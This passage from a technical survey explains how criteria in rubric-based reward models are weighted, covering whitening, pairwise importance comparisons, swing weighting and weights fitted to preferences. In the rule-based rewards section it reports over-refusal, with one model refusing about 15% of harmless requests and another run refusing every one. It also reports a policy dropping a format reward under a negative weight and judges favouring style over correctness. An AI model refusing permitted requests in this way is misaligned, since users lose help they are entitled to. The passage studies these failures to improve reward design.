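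Equal weights prevent a reversal between two criteria but not always among three. Suppose one criterion has correlation c with each of two others, which are uncorrelated with each other. With standardised scores, the formula Σ^(−1/2)·1 gives the first criterion a negative weight once c exceeds 2/3. This could happen when a broad criterion stays in a rubric alongside the two narrower ones that replaced it, so RRD's filter for redundant criteria may prevent a negative weight as well as tidy the rubric.

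Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems, with a weight of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. A response could earn the format reward only if it was also correct. Early in training the two rewards correlated at about 0.98, so a correct answer in the wrong format got a higher advantage than one in the right format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately and does not whiten, both rewards reached 0.86.

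As the model stopped using the format, the correlation between the two rewards fell to about 0.41 by step 50. But the method estimated the correlation with a slow-moving average of past values, which kept the estimate above 0.55 and the format weight negative.

The tool-calling runs did not collapse in this way. With three or four rewards, the whitened method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten comparisons, by almost 4% on average. But it was no more accurate on new prompts, scoring 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446 with three rewards and about 0.49 against 0.52 with four, where only two runs per method had scores. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of whitening, because the method also normalises rewards over the whole batch instead of per prompt.

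With three rewards, the length reward had a negative weight (−0.15) at the average correlations. The policy had little to gain from lowering the length reward, because it varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses with any accuracy reward. But in the maths runs, the policy could give up the whole format reward without losing accuracy.

Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened. They also advise against whitening a safety reward unless something prevents its weight from going negative, although they ran no experiments with safety rewards.

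### Discounting overlap without whitening

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discounts overlapping criteria in a way that can't produce negative weights. A judge compares every pair of sampled responses on each criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. A criterion's weight is the spread of its win rates multiplied by the sum of 1 − ρ over all the other criteria, where ρ is its correlation with each of them.

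This correction for copies works better in short rubrics. If a rubric has three criteria with equal spread, two of them copies and the third unrelated, each copy gets half the weight of the third, so the repeated requirement counts exactly once. In a rubric of 20 criteria that are unrelated except for one pair of copies, each copy gets 18/19 of the weight of any other criterion, so the repeated requirement counts almost twice. MatrixReward's own rubrics have only three to five criteria.

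The method then blends these weights with importance weights from the language model that wrote the rubric. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks after training with the blend and 60.24 after training with the importance weights alone. A version that measured spread but ignored correlation reached 61.46, so the discount for overlap probably accounts for only part of the gain.

MatrixReward scores a response by its distance from the best and worst results in the group. Adjusting that distance for covariance, which works much like whitening, lowered the average from 63.02 to 61.05. MatrixReward attributes the drop to whitening playing down the quality that criteria share and emphasising what is specific to each one. RRD's use of unlabelled scores has the same weakness, although whitening still did better there.

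Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, deal with overlap at the level of dimensions. They sorted the criteria of chat rubrics into five dimensions and found that during training the total reward rose while scores on conciseness criteria fell. They attribute this to the dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria, which dominate the total. To fix this, they normalise each dimension's score within the group of responses and then weight the dimensions equally.

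With this change, Qwen3-4B averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard v2.0, a chat benchmark, late in training, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary rubric reward. The gain on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was smaller, from 53.8 to 55.7. This fits the explanation, since the medical training rubrics were already more balanced. Normalising the dimensions separately may also have contributed to the gains.

Xia and colleagues also combine a rubric with a general reward model, whose score largely overlaps with the rubric's. They keep only the part of that score that cannot be predicted from the rubric's dimensions. For a single dimension A and a reward-model score P, both standardised and with correlation ρ, that part is (P − ρA) / √(1 − ρ²). They report that this method beat both training on a single reward and simply adding the rewards.

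This approach can also reverse a weight. Adding the remainder to A with equal weight gives A itself a weight of 1 − ρ/√(1 − ρ²), which is negative when ρ is above 0.71. Here the reversal affects the rubric rather than the signal added to it, even with equal weights.

### Overlap and importance

Correlations don't show how much a criterion matters. If criteria are uncorrelated and have the same variance, whitening gives them all the same weight, whether they concern a drug dose or a heading. Suppose three of a rubric's five criteria concern the dose and correlate with one another at 0.8, while the other two concern style and are uncorrelated with every other criterion. Whitening reduces the dose's share of the weight from 60% to 48%. This improves the weighting if the writer repeated the dose by accident, but it is a mistake if they repeated it because it matters most.

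## Asking people or models for the weights

An expert or a language model has to judge how much each criterion matters, and the answer depends a good deal on how the question is phrased.

### Points from physicians

For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, excluding 0. Positive points reward something useful and negative points penalise something harmful. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the official calculation, which divides the total points of the criteria a response meets by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric.

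*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for answering a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 points if it doesn't advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. If these were the only criteria, a response with good posture advice and nothing else would score (9 − 5)/15 = 0.27. Adding the advice to seek help would raise the score to 0.60.

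Writing a criterion as a reward instead of a penalty can make little difference. Replacing the 5-point penalty with a 5-point reward for including the warning turns every score R into (15R + 5)/20, which doesn't change the order of the responses or their GRPO advantages.

This equivalence no longer holds if negative scores are raised to zero. The official calculation lets a single conversation score below zero and limits only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each response's score instead. The penalty then has no effect on a response with no useful advice, which scores 0 with or without the warning.

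HealthBench's points are also not comparable between conversations. Each conversation counts equally in the average, so 9 points are worth much more in a rubric with 15 positive points than in one with 100.

It's not clear whether a second physician would have chosen similar points. HealthBench checks its grading against physicians' judgments, but *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that this check collected only met or not-met labels for each criterion. The labels can show how often physicians agree on whether a response meets a criterion, but not how closely they agree on how many points it should be worth.

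### Expert weights against a simulated panel

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) tested expert weights more directly, on 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. The researchers turned the votes into a score for each criterion, from −1 (nobody considers it essential) to +1 (everybody does), and calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the size of the experts' weights.

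The correlation averaged 0.195 over 48 rubrics. The other 12 had no defined correlation because the panel rated all the criteria within each rubric the same. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, so the heavier criteria tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential.

The panel, however, consisted of five expert profiles that GPT-5.5 invented for each task, such as an interventional cardiologist and a clinical documentation auditor for a task on cardiac care. A low correlation could therefore mean that the experts set poor weights, or that GPT-5.5 misjudged what the task requires.

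Chance could explain most of the 10 rubrics that Aich and colleagues describe as weighting their criteria backwards. The rubrics have about 15 criteria on average, judging by how many the researchers removed when they deleted half of each, and a rank correlation based on 15 items is very imprecise. Even if the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, roughly 11 of 48 would come out negative.

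In the same study, the experts gave an average of 83.5% of the total weight to criteria that most of the panel considered essential. The two groups therefore largely agreed on where most of the weight should go, though they agreed much less on the order of individual criteria. But a response could fail the lightest essential criterion and still keep 95% of the score on average.

Such problems are hard to find by reading the criteria. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential to inessential criteria without changing any wording, 16 of their 17 other measures of rubric quality did not change. The one that did was the only one whose formula includes the weights.

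### Labels and numbers from a language model

Expert weights are expensive, and a dataset with a separate rubric for every prompt needs many of them, so developers often ask a language model instead. One option is to have the model label each criterion, using labels such as Gunjal and colleagues' "Essential" and "Optional", and then convert each label to a fixed number. The model then doesn't have to choose between 70 and 75 points for a criterion, but the choice of numbers for the labels matters. If "Essential" is worth 1, it takes four optional criteria to outweigh an essential one when "Optional" is worth 0.3, and six when it is worth 0.2.

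The other option is to ask for numbers directly, like the importance scores from 0 to 100 in the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues doubt that language models can do this reliably, because the model has to judge the whole rubric at once. They cite evidence that models' numerical ratings of text are inconsistent and that, when a model rates several attributes together, one rating pulls the others toward it (anchoring).

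### Comparing two criteria at a time

Yang and colleagues instead propose Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which asks a model only which of two criteria is more important. It builds on a method Thomas Saaty published in 1977 for deriving priorities from pairwise comparisons.

The weighting model, usually GPT-4.1 in the experiments, receives the user's prompt, the full rubric and two highlighted criteria, but no responses. Its instructions define importance as scoring weight, so a response must lose more credit for failing the more important criterion. A criterion tied to an explicit demand in the prompt ranks above one about general quality. The model can also answer "neutral".

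Because language models are sensitive to the order of the options, ICW asks about every pair of criteria in both orders. If both answers favour criterion i over criterion j, the entries in a comparison matrix are a fixed ratio α for i against j and 1/α for j against i. If the answers disagree or either is neutral, both entries are 1.

Suppose the model compares the importance of the three criteria for the capital of France, with α = 3. It rates accuracy above both the heading and the closing, and the heading above the closing. The first three columns of numbers below are the comparison matrix.

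| | Accuracy | Heading | Closing | Product of row | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

ICW takes its weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that, when multiplied by the matrix, comes out scaled by a constant λ. With three criteria, it is easy to find by hand by taking the cube root of the product of each row's entries and dividing each root by the sum of all three. As a check, multiplying the accuracy row by the weights gives 1 × 0.584 + 3 × 0.281 + 3 × 0.135 = 1.83, which is about 3.14 times accuracy's weight of 0.584. The other two rows give the same multiple. With these weights, the plain correct answer beats the decorated wrong one by 0.58 to 0.42.

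No weights can match all three comparisons exactly. If accuracy counts three times as much as the heading, and the heading three times as much as the closing, accuracy should count nine times as much as the closing, but the matrix has 3 for that comparison. The eigenvector is a compromise that gives accuracy 2.08 times the weight of the heading and 4.33 times the weight of the closing.

If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of criteria K, and it grows as they become less consistent. Saaty's consistency index is (λ − K)/(K − 1), which is 0.068 here. Dividing it by the average index of random matrices of the same size, which is 0.58 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.12. If accuracy were judged more important than the heading, the heading more important than the closing, and the closing more important than accuracy, the ratio would be 1.15 and all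 three weights would be equal.

The usual limit for the consistency ratio is 0.1, so even the sensible ranking in the table would fail, although its judgments do not contradict one another. It would fail because every comparison uses the same ratio α. Yang and colleagues recognise this and treat the consistency ratio as a relative measure. They also prove that the eigenvector preserves the order of the criteria whenever the judgments contain no contradictions.

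If the consistency ratio is above a threshold τ, the model compares all pairs again in both orders, given its previous answers and reasons. ICW keeps the new matrix only if its ratio is lower. The experiments allowed one revision. A lower ratio doesn't guarantee better weights, since a model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect ratio of 0 and equal weights.

The choice of α limits how much one criterion can dominate. If a rubric has one essential criterion and m equally important minor ones, the essential criterion has α times the weight of each minor one, so it outweighs all of them combined only if α is greater than m.

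ICW also takes a fair amount of compute, because each round requires K(K − 1) queries for K criteria. A rubric of ten criteria needs 90 queries, or 180 with a revision. GPT-4.1 processed between about 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per prompt on average, depending on the benchmark. But the weights need to be computed only once per prompt, no matter how many responses they are used to score.

*Doc2AHP* (2026) also uses a comparison matrix, because direct numerical answers are unstable. Several model agents contribute comparisons, and a leading agent gives advice in words, such as "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost". The method turns this advice into inequalities that the weights must satisfy, then looks for the weights that best fit the combined matrix.

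### How well the weights rank responses

Yang and colleagues compared ICW with equal weights and seven other weighting methods on six sets of preference pairs. All methods used the same rubrics and judge verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, with ties counting half. "Averaged numbers" are direct weights averaged over repeated answers, and "labels" is the method of Gunjal and colleagues. The bottom row is the mean of the six results above it.

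| Benchmark | Equal | Direct numbers | Averaged numbers | Labels | Whitened | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench (hard prompts, expert-written rubrics) | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA (scholarly questions) | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench (objectively correct answers) | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Chat (subtle errors, misleading style) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
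| Chat-Hard (subtle differences) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Precise-IF (exact instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Mean | 73.0 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

Asking for numbers directly was hardly better than equal weighting overall, and it was worse on RM-Chat and Chat-Hard. Labels and averaged numbers each gained about 1.5 points over equal weights, more than half of ICW's gain of 2.6. Ties count half, so breaking them at random would add nothing on average. The gains therefore suggest that these weights contain some information about which criteria matter.

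ICW's lead over the other methods is less certain. Yang and colleagues chose α and τ separately for each benchmark, and if they used the same pairs to choose them as to measure accuracy, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. However, they found that ICW beat whitened weights, the strongest alternative, on average across four of the benchmarks at every α of 2 or more that they tried. ICW's lead therefore doesn't depend on one particular setting, though the size of the lead may.

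Some of the differences are also tiny. Accuracies on ResearchQA change in steps of about 0.3 points, which suggests that it has at most about 340 pairs. ICW beats equal weights there by about ten pairs at most, and whitened weights by one.

Much of ICW's gain seems to come from asking about each pair of criteria separately. When the weighting model compared all pairs in a single query, accuracy fell on every benchmark and dropped below equal weighting on JudgeBench (75.8%) and Chat-Hard (80.3%). Leaving out the revision step made no difference on JudgeBench but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on Chat-Hard, which was ICW's entire gain there.

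But comparing criteria in pairs does not by itself guarantee good weights. MAPLE, another method in the test, has several language models compare criteria in pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. It averaged 74.0%, lower than the simpler labels.

The judge mattered much more than the weights. On JudgeBench, equal weighting scored 58.9% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 80.2% with Gemini-3.5-Flash. ICW beat equal weighting in 29 of the 30 combinations of judge and benchmark, but never by more than 2.8 points on JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues caution that a weighting model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare, and suggest using comparisons from experts in those fields.

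Direct weights have a mixed record in training too. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with weights predicted by GPT-4o in training three models. Over six benchmarks, GPT-4o's weights gave a slightly lower average for Qwen2.5-7B (43.25 against 43.49) and slightly higher ones for Qwen3-8B (58.64 against 58.01) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (66.36 against 65.47). Training with either set of weights raised the averages by about 8 to 12 points over the untrained models, so the choice between them mattered comparatively little.

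### Importance depends on the range

All these methods involve asking people or models some version of "how important is this?" Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, have long objected that this question has no definite answer until the range of outcomes is fixed.

The objection follows from the arithmetic of a weighted sum. If each score runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, a criterion's weight is how much the total rises when that criterion goes from worst to best. If the worst and best outcomes are further apart, the weight has to be larger.

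Suppose a developer scores brevity by giving the shortest response to each prompt a 1 and the longest a 0. For one prompt the responses run from 100 to 150 words, and for another from 100 to 1,000. If every extra word is equally annoying, the difference in annoyance between the shortest and longest responses is 18 times as large for the second prompt, so brevity's weight relative to accuracy's should be 18 times as large too. Someone who says only that brevity is a tenth as important as accuracy will be badly wrong about at least one of the prompts.

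*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on how weights change with the range of outcomes. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range, although they should have.

*Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics* (Pape, 2020) gives an example from human resources. Running the payroll is highly important, but improving it has little value because most Western organisations already do it well. A direct rating of importance would not reflect this. Pape adds that people may also interpret points on the scale differently, such as a 5 out of 10.

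In swing weighting, which Pape and others credit to von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1986), the expert rates improvements instead. As *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes it, the expert imagines an option that is bad on every criterion and chooses which criterion to improve first. That improvement gets 100 points. The expert then rates the other improvements relative to it, and dividing each score by the total gives the weights. For a question about the capital of France, correcting the answer might get 100 points, adding a heading 10 and adding a friendly closing 5, which gives weights of 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04.

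The UK government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the critical element of the analysis because it accounts for how much the best and worst options differ on each criterion as well as how important it is.

Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off weighting is similar but compares two criteria at a time. The expert considers two imaginary options that differ only on those criteria and adjusts one until both seem equally good. If a response that leaves out one minor fact but is 200 words shorter seems just as good as the complete one, including that fact is worth 200 extra words. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a given loss on another.

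The objection is less serious for rubrics with yes/no criteria, because the range always runs from failing to passing. But failures can differ greatly in severity. If a criterion requires a safe dose of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, a response that recommends 100 mEq and one that recommends 1,500 both fail. A single weight has to cover both errors, and a label like "Essential" doesn't show which one its author had in mind. A second criterion for dangerously high doses, with its own weight, would separate them.

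*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) criticizes swing weighting for asking people to imagine unnatural options that are at their worst in every respect but one. In a rubric, this could mean judging how much a friendly closing improves a response that is wrong and useless in every other way. Most people would probably say not at all, even if they value a friendly closing on a good response. The paper's method therefore starts from a reference option and changes one attribute at a time.

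ICW's instructions come fairly close to this, since they define importance by how much credit a response should lose for failing a criterion. But the weighting model only judges which failure is worse, and α sets the size of the difference. ICW therefore treats a slightly worse failure the same as one that is twenty times worse.

### Judging responses instead of criteria

Another way to learn about weights is to ask about whole responses. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) start with all the weightings that a rubric's owners would accept, and name a winner only if all those weightings favour the same response.

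In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A meets the first two criteria by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost. Response B meets the other two by recommending one option and using at most 12 words. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, B wins by the same margin. If the rubric allows both weightings, it doesn't determine a winner.

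The owners can narrow the range by setting limits on the weights or by judging some reference pairs. Each judgment rules out some weightings, as a preference label does, without requiring the owners to say how important a criterion is in the abstract.

Pan and colleagues also tested what language models do when nobody supplies weights. They gave six models exact results on five yes/no criteria and told them to pick a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In 1,345 pairs, each response was better on at least one criterion, so the models should never have picked a winner, but they did in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response again after the two had swapped places. All 577 times, it chose the response that met more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting, so the models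 in effect weighted the criteria equally. In a separate test, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

Partial information about the weights settles some conflicts between criteria, but the resulting verdicts are less reliable than those that don't depend on the weights. On HUMAINE, a dataset of human ratings, Pan and colleagues set limits on the trade-offs between criteria, which raised the share of pairs with a clear winner by 2.5 percentage points. Of these new verdicts, 3.9% went against the rater's overall preference, compared with 0.9% for pairs where the weights did not matter because one response was at least as good on every criterion.

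## Learning the weights from preference labels

A person choosing the better of two responses weighs accuracy against style, length and whatever else they notice, even if nobody asks them to. Researchers can therefore infer the weights from these preferences instead of asking how important each criterion is. They score the responses on each criterion, collect overall preferences between the same responses, and look for the weights that make the scores best predict the preferences.

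### Weights in people's ratings

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, learned weights for ten types of error from ratings of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked which types of error each text had, such as a factual mistake or a refusal to answer a reasonable request. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. A linear regression then gave each type of error a weight, which is the number of points the overall rating drops when that error is present.

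Six of the ten types got a weight above zero. Refusal had by far the most influence, while factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request counted for much less.

Harmfulness and some other error types expected to matter hardly ever occurred, so the results don't show that people don't mind harmful text. The types with zero weight each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. Hosking and colleagues used the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises weights and sets small ones to zero. With the usual form of the Lasso and their penalty of 0.01, an error found in 1% of texts and unrelated to the other errors gets zero weight unless it lowers the rating by more than about 1 point. An error found in 0.5% of texts would have to lower the rating by about 2 points, which is half the scale.

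The low weight on factual errors is also ambiguous. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on an agreement measure where 1 is perfect) than about refusals (0.94), and in a second experiment they found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. Raters can't mark a text down for an error they miss, so the weight reflects both how much they mind errors and how often they notice them.

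### Weights in a judge's verdict

Language models used as judges have implicit weights too. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) told a judge to compare each response with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, and to give an overall preference. They did not tell the judge how to combine the five criteria. Across a set of models of very different quality, the overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the style scores, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

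These are correlations, not weights. Most of the models had nearly the same safety score, so safety could explain little of the difference between them, however heavily the judge weighted it. The judge also gave the overall verdict and the five separate ones together, so a good overall impression could have made its verdict on style more favourable.

Feuer and colleagues avoided some of these problems by altering all of the top-scoring model's responses in just one respect at a time and having a judge score them again. Making the responses sarcastic lowered the score by 96%, and making them extremely brief lowered it by 63%. Making one important fact in each response wrong lowered it by only 13%, and making the wording bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%. These changes are not comparable in size, since sarcasm affected the entire response and the error only one claim. But few developers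 would choose weights that penalize a sarcastic correct answer so much more than a polite wrong one.

A judge that reads a whole rubric and returns a single score, as in one of Gunjal and colleagues' methods, also applies its own weights, and a developer would have to recover them from its scores in the same way. These weights may differ from the nearly equal ones that Pan and colleagues observed, because the models in that test received exact yes/no results and did not have to assess the responses themselves.

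### Fitting weights to pairs

When the verdicts are choices between two responses, the usual approach is to put the weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K)

Here d_k is the first response's score on criterion k minus the second's. We choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. This is logistic regression without a constant term. We omit the constant because swapping the two responses should turn a probability of 80% into one of 20%.

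If each pair differs on only one yes/no criterion, the weights are easy to find by hand. The table shows invented labels for answers to the question about the capital of France, with 100 pairs per row.

| The only difference | Times the response that meets the criterion wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct capital | 88 | ln(88/12) = 1.99 |
| Heading | 62 | ln(62/38) = 0.49 |
| Friendly closing | 56 | ln(56/44) = 0.24 |

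For the plain correct answer against the decorated wrong one, the sum is 1.99 − 0.49 − 0.24 = 1.26, which gives the correct answer a 78% chance of winning. A developer can check this prediction against real choices between such answers. If the correct answer won 95% of the time, adding up the criteria would be the wrong model of how people judge these answers, perhaps because they hardly care about headings once an answer is wrong.

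Even with 300 labels, the standard errors of the three weights are about 0.31, 0.21 and 0.20, too large for us to tell whether a heading matters more than a friendly closing.

Careless labelling also affects the weights. If a random 20% of the labels were reversed, the expected weights would fall to 0.98, 0.29 and 0.14, and accuracy would count 3.4 times as much as a heading instead of 4.1 times. The shrinkage common to all the weights doesn't affect how the weighted sum ranks responses, but it matters if the sum is added to another reward.

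### Fitting weights to a written policy

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted OpenAI's chat models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They added a fitted sum to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

A language model estimated the probability that each of a list of short statements was true of a response, for example that it contains an apology or criticises the user. Mu and colleagues used these probabilities as features in the sum, together with the probabilities of broader classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable". They used 18 features when the right response to a request was to comply, 20 when it was to refuse briefly and 23 when it was to refuse more sympathetically.

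They did not fit the weights to human preferences. Instead, they wrote down how the model should behave and had a language model generate four responses to each prompt. For a harmful request these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and an answer with the disallowed content. The written policy determined their order. For each pair in that order, the fit minimised

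max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the total reward, including the helpfulness score. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the harmful answer 2.0 and the perfect refusal 0.5. The weighted features then have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points. If the helpfulness model had already preferred the refusal by 1 point, this pair would need no correction. The right weights therefore depend on the reward model they supplement, and a developer who replaces that model should fit them again.

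Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per type of request were enough for a low error rate. With four responses per prompt, two of them tied, 300 prompts give 1,500 ranked pairs for around 20 weights, or about 75 pairs per weight. Dawes's rule of thumb is 15 to 20 observations per weight.

For comparison, Mu and colleagues also trained a model on safety ratings from experienced annotators. Researchers who did not know which model had written which response then judged the results:

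| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. The model trained with the rule-based reward was slightly less safe and avoided most of those refusals. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the fitted weights, because the two methods also differ in where the criteria and labels come from.

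In an earlier and much worse run with the human data, the model refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons, which included too few examples of a refusal ranked low. A fitted weight can fail for the same reason. If the labels prefer the refusal in every pair where only one response refuses, a larger weight on refusing always fits them better, and the estimate grows without limit unless there is a penalty on large weights.

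### Reward models with several attributes

HelpSteer2 is a dataset of about 20,000 responses that people rated on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. Developers can use such ratings to train a reward model that predicts each attribute separately, but they then need weights to combine the predictions into one score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that developers tuned a weight for each attribute in two large reward models trained on HelpSteer2, Nemotron-4-340B and Llama-3-70B.

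*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the HelpSteer work as a grid search on the benchmark dataset, in which the developers tried many combinations of weights and kept the one that did best. The paper warns of data leakage. A benchmark that was used to choose the weights can't show how well they work on new data.

Verbosity is hard to weight because it describes a response without measuring its quality. If longer responses get higher verbosity ratings, a plain average of all attribute ratings rewards length. Giving verbosity a weight of zero is not enough to remove this effect, since the ratings of other attributes also tend to rise with length.

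*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 attributes and corrects their scores for verbosity. It subtracts λ times the verbosity score from each attribute's score, with λ chosen separately for each attribute so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity. If helpfulness and verbosity are standardised and correlate at 0.6, λ is 0.6 and the adjusted score is helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity. Of two equally helpful responses, the more verbose one therefore scores lower. Although all the assigned weights are positive or zero, verbosity has a negative weight in the total, equal to minus the weighted average of the λs over the other attributes.

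ArmoRM is also unusual in that its weights depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily provoke an unsafe response but much less when someone wants help with mathematics. A small neural network, called the gating network, takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input and outputs 19 weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained this network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept the rest of the model fixed. Since the gating network's only input comes from the prompt, both responses in a pair get the same weights.

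This flexibility requires far more data than learning one set of weights. The gating network has over two million parameters between its hidden layers alone, and according to Zhang and colleagues, it was trained on about a million samples. ArmoRM clearly outperformed the ordinary reward model it was built from, but that comparison measures the combined effect of the attribute ratings and the gating network.

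Preference labels can also improve the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with two outputs that share an internal representation. One output learns an overall score from preference pairs, and the other learns the separate attribute ratings. The pairs are easier to collect than the ratings, and are meant to train the shared representation to separate good responses from bad ones.

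In one experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on HelpSteer2 and 40,000 preference pairs. The plain average of the attribute scores picked the better response on RewardBench 79.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% for a model trained on the attribute ratings alone. Both averages weighted the attributes equally, so the whole 13.9-point gain came from better attribute scores. With Gemma-2B as the base model and the same data, the overall score also improved, from 64.2% to 71.0%.

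They then added a gating network like ArmoRM's to an 8-billion-parameter version, which averaged 90.4% on RewardBench. ArmoRM had the same average after training on about 16 times as much data. The Llama-3-70B model reached 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues list 93.7% for Nemotron-4-340B, but the numbers in that row seem to be shifted by one column. The row's last four numbers average 92.0, which matches its first number, so the correct average is probably 92.0%.

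### Giving less weight to rules with scattered ratings

ENCORE sets weights without fitting them to labels, although its justification comes from preference data. Li and colleagues had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings and how often the response people preferred got the higher rating. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the scale, so it is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

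Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the preferred response. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

e^(−H_k/τ)

where H_k is the rule's entropy and τ controls how strongly entropy counts. With the default τ = 2, the weights stay fairly close to equal. On a five-point scale, a rule whose ratings are all equally common has an entropy of ln 5 = 1.61. A rule that gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33 and gets 1.9 times as much weight. The largest possible ratio is √5, or about 2.2.

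Li and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that when a developer gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, a rule's weight moves only if its ratings tend to agree or disagree with the labels. If a rule's ratings are random, some pairs push its weight up and others push it down, so a weight that starts near zero stays there.

This is correct for random ratings but shows little about entropy. The theorem defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones, which is different from having high entropy. A rule that gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0 has the highest entropy possible with two values, yet it is always right. A rule that rates every response the same has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, but it cannot distinguish between responses. The case for ENCORE therefore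 rests on the observed correlations, which come from only ten rules.

MatrixReward does almost the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which the responses to a prompt differ more. The two approaches can be partly reconciled. A criterion can rank responses to the same prompt only if their scores differ, whereas ENCORE measures spread over the whole dataset, which also includes differences between prompts and rater noise.

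The table shows average accuracy on the safety tasks of RewardBench for two base models. Only the weights differ within a column.

| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
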